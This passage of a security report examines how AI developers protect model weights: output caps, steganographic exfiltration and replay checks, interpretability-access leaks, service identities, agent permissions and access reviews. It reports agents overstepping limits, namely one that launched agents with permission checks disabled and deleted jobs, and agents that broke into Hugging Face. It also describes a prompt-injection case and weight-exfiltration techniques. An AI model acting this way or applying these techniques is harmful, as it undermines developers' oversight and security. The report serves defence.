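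The limit has to apply to all the machines together. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If each server can send a megabyte a second, the attacker can copy two terabytes in 200 seconds. Thiergart and colleagues would also enforce the limit in hardware, so that an intruder with administrator rights can't raise it.

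Personal allowances have the same problem. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could have a gigabyte of output a month, with a maximum of, say, 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need 167 years to take two terabytes, but 50 accounts could take it in a little over three years. RAND also advises assuming that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than its files, which cuts the time for 50 accounts to four months or less. The allowances are a good defence against one person, but an intruder who controls many accounts could still succeed unless there is also a limit on total output.

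Anthropic considered its preliminary limits more experimental than its other new security measures, most of which followed established practice, and it did not say what speed the limits allowed. Developing them required the company to find out how data was leaving its systems, which immediately helped it detect and respond to attacks. The design includes blocking unusual traffic. Anthropic said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

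RAND's experts disagreed sharply about these limits on outgoing data. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both could be right about different systems, because a research server that returns charts and scores sends out very little data, while a popular product sends out a great deal.

Brown and colleagues imagine a service with 100 million daily users, each receiving ten pages of text, or about three terabytes a day in total. Their example model, modelled on GPT-4, takes up 3.6 terabytes. An output limit high enough to serve those users would therefore let out as much data as the whole model contains in little more than a day. Video would require a far higher limit, because half an hour of it contains more than 37,000 times as much data as the ten pages. They suggest producing images and speech on separate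 machines, so that only the language model's own output has to leave the servers that hold its weights.

### Compression and slow leaks

The sixteenfold reduction in the table comes from the same paper. Developers already shrink models, but they need the smaller version to run efficiently. A thief doesn't, and can repair a badly compressed model later by training it a little more. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight and then retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of its original training data. It scored 54.9% on a general knowledge test, compared with 56.5% before. (They call this sixteenfold compression. If the original used 16 bits per weight, it is nearer fourteen.)

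The results were worse for a model with 7 billion weights, whose score fell from 70.5% to 65.5% at three bits per weight and to 48.5% at one and a half bits. It had only a twentieth as much retraining, which may explain much of the difference. The paper's claim of compression up to a hundredfold or more is based on how closely a larger model's compressed weights matched the originals. Brown and colleagues didn't test how well that compressed model worked, so their results don't show that a thief could shrink a frontier model a hundredfold and still use it. A developer setting a limit should still allow for a factor of ten or more, as RAND advised before these experiments.

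To estimate what compression does for a thief, Brown and colleagues imagine one who controls the servers and poses as 200,000 ordinary customers. The thief hides stolen data in a tenth of the text they receive. That carries 600 megabytes a day, so 3.6 terabytes would take 6,000 days, or more than sixteen years. Compressing the weights 32 times, an extreme figure, cuts this to 188 days. If the company has a 0.1% chance of noticing on any given day, the thief's chance of finishing undetected is

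0.999⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.2% without compression, and

0.999¹⁸⁸ ≈ 83% with it.

The result depends heavily on the daily chance of detection, which is a guess. If that chance were 1%, the thief who compresses the weights would succeed only about 15% of the time.

A model usually has several reasonable choices for the next word, so a compromised server can hide stolen data in its answers by picking words that encode the next few bits. The customer sees a normal answer. In Rinberg and colleagues' defence, the company fixes the seed, a number that determines the model's seemingly random choices. A second, trusted machine can then repeat the calculation and check whether it would have chosen the same words. Checking a finished text takes considerably less computation than writing it. Small rounding differences between machines cause occasional mismatches, so the method estimates how likely each word was and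 flags the implausible ones.

In tests on a model with 30 billion weights, this reduced the data an attacker could hide to under 0.5% of the traffic, with a false alarm rate below 1%. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out a terabyte a day would then take more than 200 days instead of one. These benefits don't simply add to those of other defences, because attackers can combine methods too. If the thief could also shrink the model sixteenfold, the theft would take about two weeks.

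Developers can also compress their own traffic, which would allow a lower limit. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) asked a model to rewrite its answers more briefly and then encoded them efficiently, which reduced them to about 3% of their original size. At that rate, the three terabytes of daily text would shrink to about 90 gigabytes. This thirty-threefold reduction is almost the same as the one the thief in Brown and colleagues' example gets by compressing the weights.

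A more extreme version sends only ten bits. A small model drafts an answer and asks a larger one ten yes-or-no questions about it. Depending on the test, this fixed 7% to 72% of the problems that the small model had got wrong and the large one could solve. On several tests, though, the small model did about as well when it answered its own questions, so a large part of the gain came from thinking for longer. Customers paying for the large model would probably not accept the results.

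None of this stops distillation, which trains an imitation on the model's ordinary answers. Brown and colleagues note that these imitations are usually much worse than the original. The Google DeepMind paper adds that the original model's refusals might keep an imitation from acquiring its dangerous abilities. A company can look for customers who collect an unusual number of answers, but a limit strict enough to prevent distillation would also shut out genuine customers.

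### Interpretability research

These measures are hardest to apply in Ana's own field, interpretability. RAND points out that popular software for this work gives researchers full access to the weights.

Replacing that software with a narrow interface is harder than it sounds. Much of a language model consists of steps that multiply a list of numbers x by a grid of weights W to get a new list:

y = Wx.

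Suppose the interface lets Ana choose x and returns y, as a researcher would normally want. If she sets the first number in x to 1 and all the others to 0, then y is the first column of W. If x has 10,000 numbers, she can recover all 100 million weights in the grid with 10,000 requests, one for each column, and then do the same for the next grid.

Even if the interface refused such artificial inputs and accepted only real text, Ana could record x and y as the model processes the text. With 10,000 sufficiently varied pairs, she could solve the equations for W, at least approximately. Interpretability researchers routinely record what goes into and out of parts of a model, so a reviewer couldn't tell from her requests whether she was studying the model or stealing it.

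Thiergart and colleagues call the general problem a composition attack, in which someone combines several permitted operations to get data out. They suggest either having the chip's own software accept only approved sequences of operations, or merging several steps into one larger operation and verifying that it doesn't leak data, alone or combined with other operations. Both suit jobs that repeat the same operations. The draft lists their use for interpretability as an open question, and researchers in that field often can't specify their operations in advance.

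A limit on outgoing data is more promising, because it works whether or not anybody recognises the attack. In RAND's version, Ana can upload any code she likes and run it next to the weights, but only small results come out. She could also edit the weights, as long as the altered copy stays on the server. But if each activation is a list of 10,000 two-byte numbers, one word's activation at one layer takes up 20 kilobytes, so a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour would let her take out only twenty of them each hour. She would have to do the analysis on the server and take out only a chart or a list of the strongest patterns.

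For work that needs more freedom, RAND describes a room with an isolated computer, where researchers can see as much output as they like but can't bring in a phone or a drive. They can take out only what they remember or write down. RAND says such rooms cost more and are difficult to provide for many people.

The task force's draft is stricter. Interpretability work takes place in a sealed network zone that holds the weights, and all code must pass tests and carry a cryptographic signature before it runs there. Researchers may not write code interactively inside the zone, so they can't explore a model in the usual way, by writing a few lines, looking at the result and writing a few more. Ana could develop her analysis on a less sensitive model outside the zone and submit the finished program, but this wouldn't help with behaviour that appears only in the largest model.

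The replay check and the compression methods are working prototypes with published results, but both deal with the text a model sends to users. The replay check doesn't cover systems meant to return information about the weights, as interpretability tools often are. No developer appears to have published a test of how much an interpretability interface leaks or how much research it prevents. Until one does, the capped server looks like the best default, with an isolated room for the few experiments that can't run on it. The server lets researchers write their own code, and its protection doesn't depend on a reviewer catching every attempt to leak the weights.

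## Access held by programs: service accounts, training jobs, inference servers and AI agents

When Ana runs her analysis on a capped server, a program reads the weights for her through a service account, an identity that belongs to a program instead of a person. The storage system checks the program's permissions, not Ana's, so taking people off the access list protects the weights only if the company also controls who can make the program act.

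Suppose the company from the earlier example removes direct access from all 48 people who could read the unreleased model, leaving the training job's service account as the only entry on the access list. But any of the company's 100 staff can start a training job under that account and choose the code it runs, including a couple of lines that copy a checkpoint to a folder they can open. The number of people who can get the weights has therefore risen from 48 to 100. If each person's account has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one of these accounts is compromised has risen from 38% to 63%.

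People can use a program's identity without starting the program, too, and any count of who can reach the weights has to include them. They can:

- change its code, or a library that it loads
- send it a request that it will carry out with its own permissions
- copy the key or token that it uses to prove its identity
- take control of the machine it runs on

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that has more permissions than the person asking it to act and uses them to carry out the request without checking whether that person was allowed to make it. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988. He described a compiler (a program that translates source code) that had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The directory also held the billing records. Users could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output, and when one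 named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it.

The same thing can happen on a cluster. Suppose the company runs a converter that turns checkpoints into faster formats. Every team needs it, so the administrators let it read every model and write to every team's folder. An evaluator who has no permission to read weights asks it to convert the unreleased model's latest checkpoint and save the result with her evaluation scores. The request succeeds because the converter has permission to read the checkpoint and write to her folder. She can then open the converted weights, and the storage log shows only that the converter read the checkpoint.

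In the earlier Kubernetes example, an evaluator started her own job under the inference server's identity. Limits on who may start jobs don't help here, because she starts no job and never holds the converter's identity.

The converter could check the requester's permissions before each read. That works if the programmers get the check right, but an intruder who takes over the converter could still read every model. The company could instead give the converter no permissions of its own and have each requester pass it a temporary token for the file. The storage system would then refuse the evaluator's request, because she doesn't have permission to open the checkpoint.

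However, passing tokens along works only for people who have permission to read the weight files, which is the permission the company has been trying to take away. It would be better to create a separate permission to convert a particular model and have the converter save its output only in the central registry. A pretrainer could then get a converted model into use without being able to open it.

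### An identity for each workload

Many programs prove their identity with a password or key stored in a configuration file, and anyone who copies it can act as the program. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post about AI agents, notes that such keys don't prove who is using them, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. Moving the key to a password vault helps, but the program then needs another credential to open the vault.

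The platform that runs the program can solve this by vouching for it. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, point to SPIFFE, a framework for issuing cryptographic identities to workloads (running programs), and to SPIRE, software that implements it. The process goes roughly like this:

1. Each machine proves to a central server which machine it is, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider.
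2. An administrator registers the facts that identify each workload, such as its Kubernetes namespace, its service account and the fingerprint of its code.
3. When the workload starts, it asks a SPIRE agent on the same machine for an identity. (This agent is an ordinary program, not an AI.) The agent gets the facts about the workload from the operating system and Kubernetes, and compares them with the registration.
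4. If they match, the agent issues a certificate with the workload's name, typically valid for about an hour, and renews it before it expires.

The workload never needs a permanent secret. It presents its certificate to the storage service, which gives it a short-lived token for the files it may use. To use the certificate, the workload must prove that it has the matching private key, so a thief who copies only the certificate cannot use it. An ordinary token works for anyone who has it, but NIST recommends protocols that tie a token to a key held by its rightful user, which prevents many kinds of token theft. Neither method stops an intruder who is already inside the workload.

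Short-lived credentials for programs, like the renewable ones that staff use, limit how long a leaked copy is useful but leave the program with constant access. A training run that lasts ninety days would renew an hourly credential 2,160 times. But an administrator can cut off the program within about an hour by deleting its registration, without disturbing any other program.

#### One model version, read-only

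The token should cover only one model version, which limits what a hijacked program can leak. For most programs it should also be read-only, because an intruder with write access could replace the weights with a tampered version that others later load.

#### Machines that share their permissions

In the cloud, a machine usually has its own identity, and any program running on it can normally get that identity's credentials from a fixed local address. Administrators may let this identity read the model storage to avoid setting up permissions for each job. Every job on the machine can then read that storage, including an evaluation job that the scheduler places next to a training job.

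The machine's identity should have only the permissions it needs to start jobs, and the cluster should block jobs from reaching the local address. An intruder with administrator rights on the machine can still impersonate any program there, because the SPIRE agent relies on the operating system to identify programs. Programs that read the most valuable weights should therefore run on dedicated machines.

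#### Signed code

If the registration lists only a job's name and namespace, a certificate proves that the job started in the right place but not that it runs the right code. To control the code as well, the company can set the cluster to refuse any program without a valid signature and set its build system to sign only code that a second person has reviewed.

Requiring signed code suits inference servers, whose code changes on a schedule. It is harder for training because researchers may edit their scripts several times a day. The company could sign the standard software and let the scripts run unsigned, but the scripts have the weights in memory, so the signature would guarantee very little. It is probably more realistic to let researchers run unsigned code on less valuable models and require review for the few runs that use the most valuable ones.

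Anthropic uses a related control, a list of approved programs, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the company's own report by the security blog rud.is. Anthropic also makes privileged cloud identities reauthenticate every hour and rejects privileged operations from unapproved locations. The location rule should make a stolen key useless on the thief's own computer. Anthropic withheld its caveats on six of the ten controls it listed, so outsiders can't tell how completely these apply.

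### Permissions for three common programs

For the company in the example, the permissions might look like this:

| | Training job | Evaluation job | Inference server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | One per run | One per test | One per model version |
| Can read | Its own run's checkpoints and training data | Test questions, but no weights | One version's weights |
| Can write | New checkpoints, without changing old ones | Scores and transcripts | Usage logs |
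| Can connect to | The run's other machines and the storage it uses | An inference server | The gateway for prompts, with a limit on outgoing data |
| Who can start it | The run's own team | Evaluators | The deployment program |
| When storage access ends | At the end of the run | At the end of the test | After the weights have loaded |

The row on who can start a program is easy to leave out because it isn't part of the storage system's rules. Suppose the 40 pretrainers work in four teams of ten, each with its own run. If all four runs share one identity, an intruder with any pretrainer's account can read every run's checkpoints. If each run has its own identity, the intruder can read the checkpoints from only one run. A team that wants to continue from another team's checkpoint then needs permission to use it, which is a small inconvenience.

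Some safety tests fine-tune a model first to see what it will do without its usual refusals. An evaluation job can request the fine-tuning through an interface, so it doesn't need to read the weights even for these tests.

An inference server reads the weight files when it starts and then works from memory. Ending its storage access once the weights are loaded prevents an intruder who breaks in later from using the server's identity to fetch anything else, though it doesn't protect the copy in memory. If the server crashes, the deployment program can start a new one with fresh access.

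### Microsoft's storage link

In July 2020, AI researchers at Microsoft published a link on GitHub so that others could download their image recognition models. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, which gives anyone who has the link access to files in Azure storage. Wiz, the cloud security company that found the link, explains what went wrong in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*.

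The SAS token in Microsoft's link gave access to the whole storage account, including 38 terabytes of private data, although such a token can be limited to a single file. The files included backups of two employees' workstations, with passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 Microsoft employees. According to Fortune (2023), Microsoft said the link exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk.

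The token also gave full control instead of read-only access, so anyone with the link could have replaced the models. The models were in a file format that can run code when loaded, so an attacker could have planted malware for everyone who followed Microsoft's download instructions. Wiz describes this as a possibility and doesn't report that anyone did it.

The token originally had a reasonable expiry date of 5 October 2021, but the day after that somebody extended it to 6 October 2051. Perhaps the downloads had stopped working, and a thirty-year token was the quickest fix. Wiz reported the link to Microsoft on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft cancelled the token two days later, almost three years after the link first appeared.

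Administrators would have had trouble spotting the problem, because the storage account was private and still looked private when they inspected it. The user's browser signs this type of token with the account's master key, and Azure keeps no record of the token. Cancelling one requires replacing the master key, which also cancels every other token signed with it. Anyone with Azure's Contributor role can fetch that key and create such tokens.

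Wiz recommends a different kind of token for temporary sharing, which Azure ties to a user's identity and limits to seven days. It also recommends a separate storage account for public files. The separate account would probably have helped most, because even a badly configured token would have exposed only files that Microsoft had decided to publish, although an attacker could still have tampered with the models.

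### Ray clusters that anyone could use

Ray is an open-source system that divides AI work among many machines. Its interface for submitting jobs originally didn't check who was submitting them, so anyone who could reach it over the network could run code on the cluster. Oligo Security reported in March 2024 that attackers had been using this to take over clusters. The *ShadowRay* entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacks, dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024.

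Ray's developer, Anyscale, disputed that this was a security flaw. Ray is designed to run submitted code, and its documentation tells users to keep clusters on a controlled network. But Oligo found official installation guides that encouraged people to expose the interface on every network connection, and specialists it spoke to didn't know the interface existed.

Oligo counted hundreds of compromised Ray clusters, each with many machines. The attackers mostly used them to mine cryptocurrency, but they had access to much more. Many clusters ran with administrator rights on their machines, and Oligo found passwords for live databases and keys for cloud, payment and AI services. In one case, the software managing Ray had administrator permissions over Kubernetes. Anyone who submitted a job could use these credentials without being on an access list.

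*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), Oligo's follow-up, reports more than 200,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand. That figure counts exposed servers, not compromised ones, and includes some decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Oligo sells software that detects such attacks, so it has an interest in the threat looking large.

In the newer campaign, attackers submitted a job to run their code on every machine in the Ray cluster. One hijacked cluster had more than a thousand machines. One server was connected to a shared drive with 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets. Some machines held the weights of companies' own models, which the attackers could have copied, though Lumelsky and Elbaz don't show that they did. The attackers were mining cryptocurrency and may not have wanted the weights.

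The GitLab Advisory Database, a public list of software flaws, now recommends turning on Ray's token authentication. This blocks anyone without a token, but it doesn't give each job a separate identity. A logged-in evaluator's job could still pick up credentials that a training job left on the same machines. Ray's documentation leaves isolating jobs from each other to the user, so a company should run jobs that handle its most valuable weights on a separate cluster.

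### The API key at Anthropic's contractors

Programs that use a commercial AI model usually identify themselves with an API key, a string of characters that they send with each prompt. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had improperly obtained an API key. They worked for data-labelling companies, which supply people to rate and write training examples. Anthropic disclosed the case in its August Risk Report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

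The contractors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform, according to rud.is, and used the key for work outside their assignments. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors didn't take any weights, reach customer data or breach the company's core networks.

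The details resemble the April news reports about outsiders who used Mythos Preview through a contractor's credentials. The accounts differ on how the people got in, and neither The Next Web nor rud.is connects the two.

The ninety-minute response was fast, but the key had already worked for weeks before Anthropic learned of the problem from a tip. Limiting the key to the models the contractors were assigned to rate might have prevented access to Mythos Preview, unless that model was one of them. Restricting the key to the platform's own servers might also have helped, depending on how the contractors used it.

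### AI agents and whose permissions they use

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the actions, such as opening files, running commands or starting jobs. When Ana starts one on her laptop, it normally runs under her account. According to NIST's blog post, this is a problem because the agent can then do everything she can and the records attribute its actions to her. If a checkpoint disappears, an investigator can't easily tell whether Ana or her agent deleted it.

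The company could give the agent its own account with permanent permissions. The agent's name would then appear in the log, but many people might share the agent, and anyone allowed to use it would get its permissions. This would make the agent a confused deputy, much like the converter.

Delegated permission avoids both problems. Ana authorises an agent to do one task for her, and the resulting token names them both. The agent can do only what all three sets of permissions allow:

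P(Ana) ∩ P(agent) ∩ P(task).

Suppose Ana may read and compare any checkpoint of an unreleased model. The company lets research agents run comparisons but not open weight files. If Ana assigns a research agent a task limited to checkpoints 41 and 42, the agent can compare those two checkpoints and do nothing else with the weights.

Such a permission is action-scoped, meaning it covers a particular action on particular files. Traditional tokens tend to be much broader. NIST's blog post mentions two remedies that build on OAuth, a widely used standard for letting one service act for a user on another. Rich Authorization Requests let a program ask for a specific action. Transaction Tokens, which are still in development, are meant to narrow permissions as an agent passes work to other agents. A job posting for OpenAI's access team also lists action-scoped permissions and full attribution for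 agents among the team's goals.

Delegation also limits the damage from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. An attacker might leave a comment in a shared code repository instructing the agent to upload the newest checkpoint to an outside address. If the agent ran under Ana's account, it could use all of her permissions to obey. With the delegated token, it could at most run the comparison Ana had asked for. The attacker might still misuse the result, so the company also has to control where the agent can send it.

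#### The deleted jobs

The same Anthropic report describes an agent that had too much freedom on a sensitive cluster, according to rud.is. An employee gave the agent an open-ended task, and old instructions caused it to start other agents with their permission checks turned off. One of these deleted a large number of jobs. Monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor the additional agents, and Anthropic discovered the incident because the jobs were missing.

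Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but can't confirm this without a record of what the agent was doing. The company has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the permission bypass. Its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

A token that let the agent delete only the jobs it had started would have prevented most of the damage, whatever the agent intended. The cluster could enforce that rule by labelling each job with the identity that created it. Investigators also wanted to know why the agent deleted the jobs, which a list of deletions would not show. Booth and colleagues ask how agents could log both their actions and their intent in a form that nobody can alter. An agent's stated intent may be wrong, so investigators would also want the instructions it received.

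#### How much access an agent needs

Least privilege depends on knowing in advance what access a task requires. Booth and colleagues ask how to apply it to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. An agent asked to find out why a model's scores fell, for example, might need the training logs, the test data or an older checkpoint, depending on what it finds.

An agent could start with very little access and request more as it needs it. But if eight researchers each have an agent that makes a request every half hour of an eight-hour day, approvers will get 128 requests a day, compared with about one from the researchers themselves, and are likely to stop reading them.

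Approving a plan in advance would mean fewer interruptions. Ana's agent could list the logs and test data it expects to use, and a program outside the agent could grant requests that fit the plan and refuse the rest. Requests involving raw weights would still go to Carla. Because the program runs outside the language model, a hidden instruction that fools the agent can't change the program's rules. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that a layer of fixed rules like this was among the most common requests in responses to a separate NIST inquiry. Many respondents also asked for agents to have their own identities and narrow credentials.

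In the same inquiry, Anthropic and Microsoft both argued that existing federal definitions of a security incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. For example, an agent could use valid permissions to delete other people's jobs, and a company whose alarms detect only unauthorised access could miss it.

#### NIST's project

NIST took comments on the concept paper from February to April 2026 and is considering a demonstration of how companies can identify agents and control their access. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the description of a conference talk by Galluzzo, who co-wrote the paper. NIST has since published a summary of the comments and still accepts new ones, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

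The proposed project covers agents that companies run on their own systems and excludes agents from untrusted outside sources. This scope fits an AI developer's internal research agents fairly well. NIST intends to produce a practice guide with working examples, but the current paper is mostly questions and a list of standards that might help.

Even a good permission system controls only the access it grants. NIST's blog post warns that agents with strict limits may still gain more access by exploiting software flaws or finding forgotten credentials. OpenAI's agents went far beyond what their developers had intended when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. An old key in a configuration file may have been harmless for years because no employee had reason to look there, but an agent searching for a way to finish its task might read every file it can open.

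## How permissions accumulate, and how they are reviewed

A forgotten key in a configuration file is one kind of leftover permission. Employees collect others as they change teams, help with projects and ask for exceptions. Security engineers call this build-up privilege creep. The interpretability researcher who changed projects but kept her old role is a simple example.

### Two years of one employee's permissions

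Suppose Dan joins the company from the earlier examples, which has one released and one unreleased model. The table shows the permissions he gains over two years.

| Month | What happens | What Dan gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | He joins the evaluation team, and his manager requests the same permissions as a colleague has | Prompts to both models, and read access to the released weights, which the colleague had kept from an earlier job in serving |
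| 6 | He helps the pretrainers for two months | Read access to the unreleased weights, through a guest group |
| 10 | He is late with a paper, and an administrator makes an exception for him | Read access to a folder of converted unreleased weights, with no end date |
| 13 | He moves to the interpretability team for the released model | Read access to the released weights, through the team's role |
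| 17 | An administrator adds the interpretability group to the group that maintains the cluster's tools | Permission to start jobs in any namespace |
| 21 | He moves to a team that writes safety reports | Access to test results |

By month 24, Dan's job requires only prompts and test results, but he can read the weights of both models. Every step had a sensible reason, and somebody may have approved each one.

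Dan's manager copied a colleague's permissions because she didn't know which ones an evaluator needs, and a set that already worked for someone was a safe choice. Copying permissions this way also passes on any that the first person no longer needs. The exception in month 10 was supposed to last until the paper was finished, but no access system can check that condition, so the permission stayed.

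Dan gained a new permission by accident in month 17. The administrator wanted a few interpretability researchers to be able to fix the cluster's tools, but added the whole interpretability group to the tools group as a single member. With this permission, Dan could read weights in the same way as the evaluator in the earlier Kubernetes example.

Dan also has duplicate permissions. If an administrator removes him from the interpretability group, he loses its role and the cluster tools, but the permission from his first day still lets him open the released weights. Groll (2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Regensburg, includes a survey of research on access policies, which warns that a company may fail to remove all of a stolen account's permissions in an emergency because it overlooks a duplicate.

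Fast growth makes these problems worse. According to The Information, Anthropic once grew from 85 to 300 employees within a year, and OpenAI from 375 to 770 in less than a year. After growth like Anthropic's, at least 215 of the 300 employees have joined within the past year, so few people at the company can know why an older permission exists.

Roles change quickly at established companies too. *Is Perfect Access Control Possible?* (Schneier, 2009) cites research by Eric Johnson of Dartmouth's business school on a group of 3,000 people that had 1,000 role changes in three months. If administrators forgot to remove the old access in one change out of twenty, the group would gain 50 sets of leftover permissions a quarter.

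Field studies describe the result. Sinclair (2013), in *Access Control In and For the Real World*, studied 52 people at four financial, software and healthcare companies and called current practice "dysfunctional at best". In an earlier chapter, Sinclair and Smith, in *Preventative Directions For Insider Threat Mitigation Via Access Control*, quote a complaint from the financial industry that nobody has any idea who has access to what, or why. These studies are old and none of the companies was an AI developer, but Kern (2026), in *Contributions to Data Quality in IAM*, still describes access policies as decaying over time through mistaken edits, outdated rules and overly generous grants. (IAM stands for identity and access management.)

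### Role explosion

A company can make its roles narrower so that each leftover role opens less. But narrow roles multiply. Suppose a larger developer has 12 teams, 8 families of models, 3 environments (training, testing and live service) and 4 actions (sending prompts, reading weights, writing them and deleting them). If each role covers one combination, the number of possible roles is

12 × 8 × 3 × 4 = 1,152.

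A ninth model family would add another 144.

Evolveum's *Role Explosion* gives a smaller example, in which three bank jobs in three cities need nine roles. Evolveum, which makes identity software, adds that an organisation with a thousand employees can easily end up with a few thousand roles, but offers no data. Open Measure's *Role Explosion (Dictionary Entry)*, a wiki page that collects literature on the subject, quotes a warning that companies can end up with one role per user, at which point roles save administrators no work.

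*Role Explosion* (Elliott and Knight, 2010) examines large organisations with constant staff turnover, and describes administering roles there as a daunting task that often falls to a small central team. It uses case studies to argue that earlier models for managing this work rested on misconceptions, and proposes a new model in the context of the Government of Canada. A small team can't know who needs each of 1,152 roles, and may assign broad ones instead.

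Most of the 1,152 possible roles would never exist. If each team works on two model families in two environments and needs two actions, 96 roles are enough. But each new project or transfer requires a role for another combination, and administrators rarely delete these roles afterwards.

The developer could define roles without specifying a team, so that "read model family 3 in testing" is the same role for everyone. That leaves 96 possible roles. But when Dan changes teams, an administrator can no longer remove all his roles labelled "evaluation" and has to judge each one separately.

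It could also merge reading, writing and deleting into one action called "manage", which would halve the original number to 576. But the program that deletes old checkpoints could then read them too.

Attributes reduce the number most. One rule can compare the model family and environment in a person's staff record with the labels on a file, and a 48-entry table can list which of the four actions each of the 12 teams may take. As already described, attributes provide no simple membership list to audit, and old entries can linger in the staff records.

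Another approach, role mining, uses software to find roles in the permissions people already have. A simple version searches for sets of permissions that many people share. If thirty evaluators can all send prompts to both models and read test results, it proposes a role with those permissions. Sinclair and Smith say such methods are quick to introduce but hard to maintain, while working out roles from people's jobs takes longer at first but brings benefits later.

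Role mining also treats existing permissions as evidence of what people need. If managers set up twenty of the thirty evaluators by copying Dan's colleague, the software may propose an evaluator role that can read the released weights, making a leftover permission official policy. The smallest set of roles may also be a poor one, because a reviewer can't easily decide whether Dan should keep a role that has no meaning outside the software that proposed it. According to the survey in Groll's thesis, researchers judge roles partly by whether they match something people recognise, such as "software developer".

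### How an access review works

In an access review, the people responsible for a team or system check existing permissions and decide which to keep. Companies also call this certification because the reviewer formally confirms the permissions that remain. Many companies hold reviews because financial or health regulations require them.

Suppose Dan's company reviews access to the unreleased weights in month 24. The review starts with a list of everybody who can read the weights, including through indirect routes like Dan's permission to start jobs.

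Each entry then needs an owner who decides whether to keep it. Dan's manager knows what he does now but may not know what the guest group opens, while the storage administrator knows what the group opens but not what Dan does. In a review that Groll studied, a manager marked two employees' permissions for removal because they had left the company, while a system administrator who hadn't heard about it approved their other permissions. For weights, the company could ask both the manager and the administrator, and remove the permission if either objects to it. *Using access reviews to reduce privilege creep*, a post on the trade blog Windows Active Directory, points out that owners also change jobs, and then nobody feels responsible for removing access.

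The owner also needs evidence. Sinclair and Smith mention two kinds, when a person last used a permission and how many colleagues share it. Dan last used the guest group seventeen months ago, and nobody else on his team belongs to it. Both facts strongly support removing him, but such evidence can mislead. Someone may need a permission only once a year, for example to submit a balance sheet. And a whole team may have inherited a permission that none of them needs.

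The owner can then keep the permission, remove it, or let Dan request it when he needs it. The company has to decide in advance what happens if the owner doesn't answer. Permission to access raw weights should probably lapse, since a researcher who still needs it will soon say so.

Okta's *Security access reviews*, the documentation for a commercial review tool, describes reviewers revoking a user's access to a resource, particular permissions within it, or membership of the groups that grant it. Removing a user from a group may also remove access they need, so the tool has to show what else the group gives access to.

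Finally, somebody runs the inventory again and tests whether Dan's account can still open a checkpoint, to confirm that the removal worked. This second pass finds duplicates like the folder from month 10. The company should also delete that folder's converted weights if nobody needs them, because anyone else who can open the folder still has access to a copy of the model.

### How well reviewers do

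Groll and three co-authors examined one quarterly review of access permissions at a European company with more than 15,000 employees. The 855 reviewers had 71,464 decisions to make, or about 84 each. They kept 93.9% of the permissions, removed 1.2% and left 4.8% undecided.

In *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024), ten specialists estimated, on average, that 22.8% of permissions in medium-sized and large organisations are excessive. If the same share applied at the European company, about 16,300 of the permissions under review were excessive, and the reviewers removed at most 887 of them, or about 5%.

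That comparison is weak, though. The specialists were guessing, and most were consultants whom the researchers knew through personal or professional contacts. The company held reviews regularly, so earlier ones may have removed the obvious leftover permissions. Groll's team expected a high approval rate because most permissions are correct. Both studies had authors who worked for Nexis, a company that sells review software and benefits if ordinary reviews look ineffective.

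Groll's team also found definite mistakes. They trained a small model to imitate each reviewer, then had the other reviewers' models vote on the permissions that reviewer had kept. Votes from models with experience of similar cases counted for more. Among 36,181 decisions about one large application, the method flagged 33 approvals, of which 30 were wrong. Some reviewers had apparently pressed the wrong button or decided too quickly. The team had set the method to flag very few cases, so the 30 errors don't show how many it missed.

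Baumer and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they knew which permissions were unnecessary. They gave 102 students a page describing what each team in an imaginary marketing department needed, and asked them to review 160 permissions, half of them unnecessary. The students took 22 minutes on average, about eight seconds per permission. Of the permissions they kept, 21.6% should have been removed. Real reviewers have more experience and more at stake, but they rarely have a written description of what each team needs.

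The researchers also tested whether a preselected answer would help. Some students saw "reject" already ticked, others saw "accept", and a third group saw neither. The "reject" group removed 48% of the permissions, compared with 42% in the group with neither. They also removed more permissions that people needed, and 22.9% of what they kept was unnecessary, compared with 21.0%. One student in each preselected group left every box unchanged.

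Requiring reviewers to give reasons does not always work either. One of the specialists told Baumer and colleagues that at a company that required a note for each permission, a reviewer typed question marks every time.

These error rates determine how many leftovers a company ends up with. Let L be the number of new leftovers between two reviews and q the share of all leftovers that a review removes. The number just before each review settles where the review removes as many as have appeared since the last one, at

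L/q.

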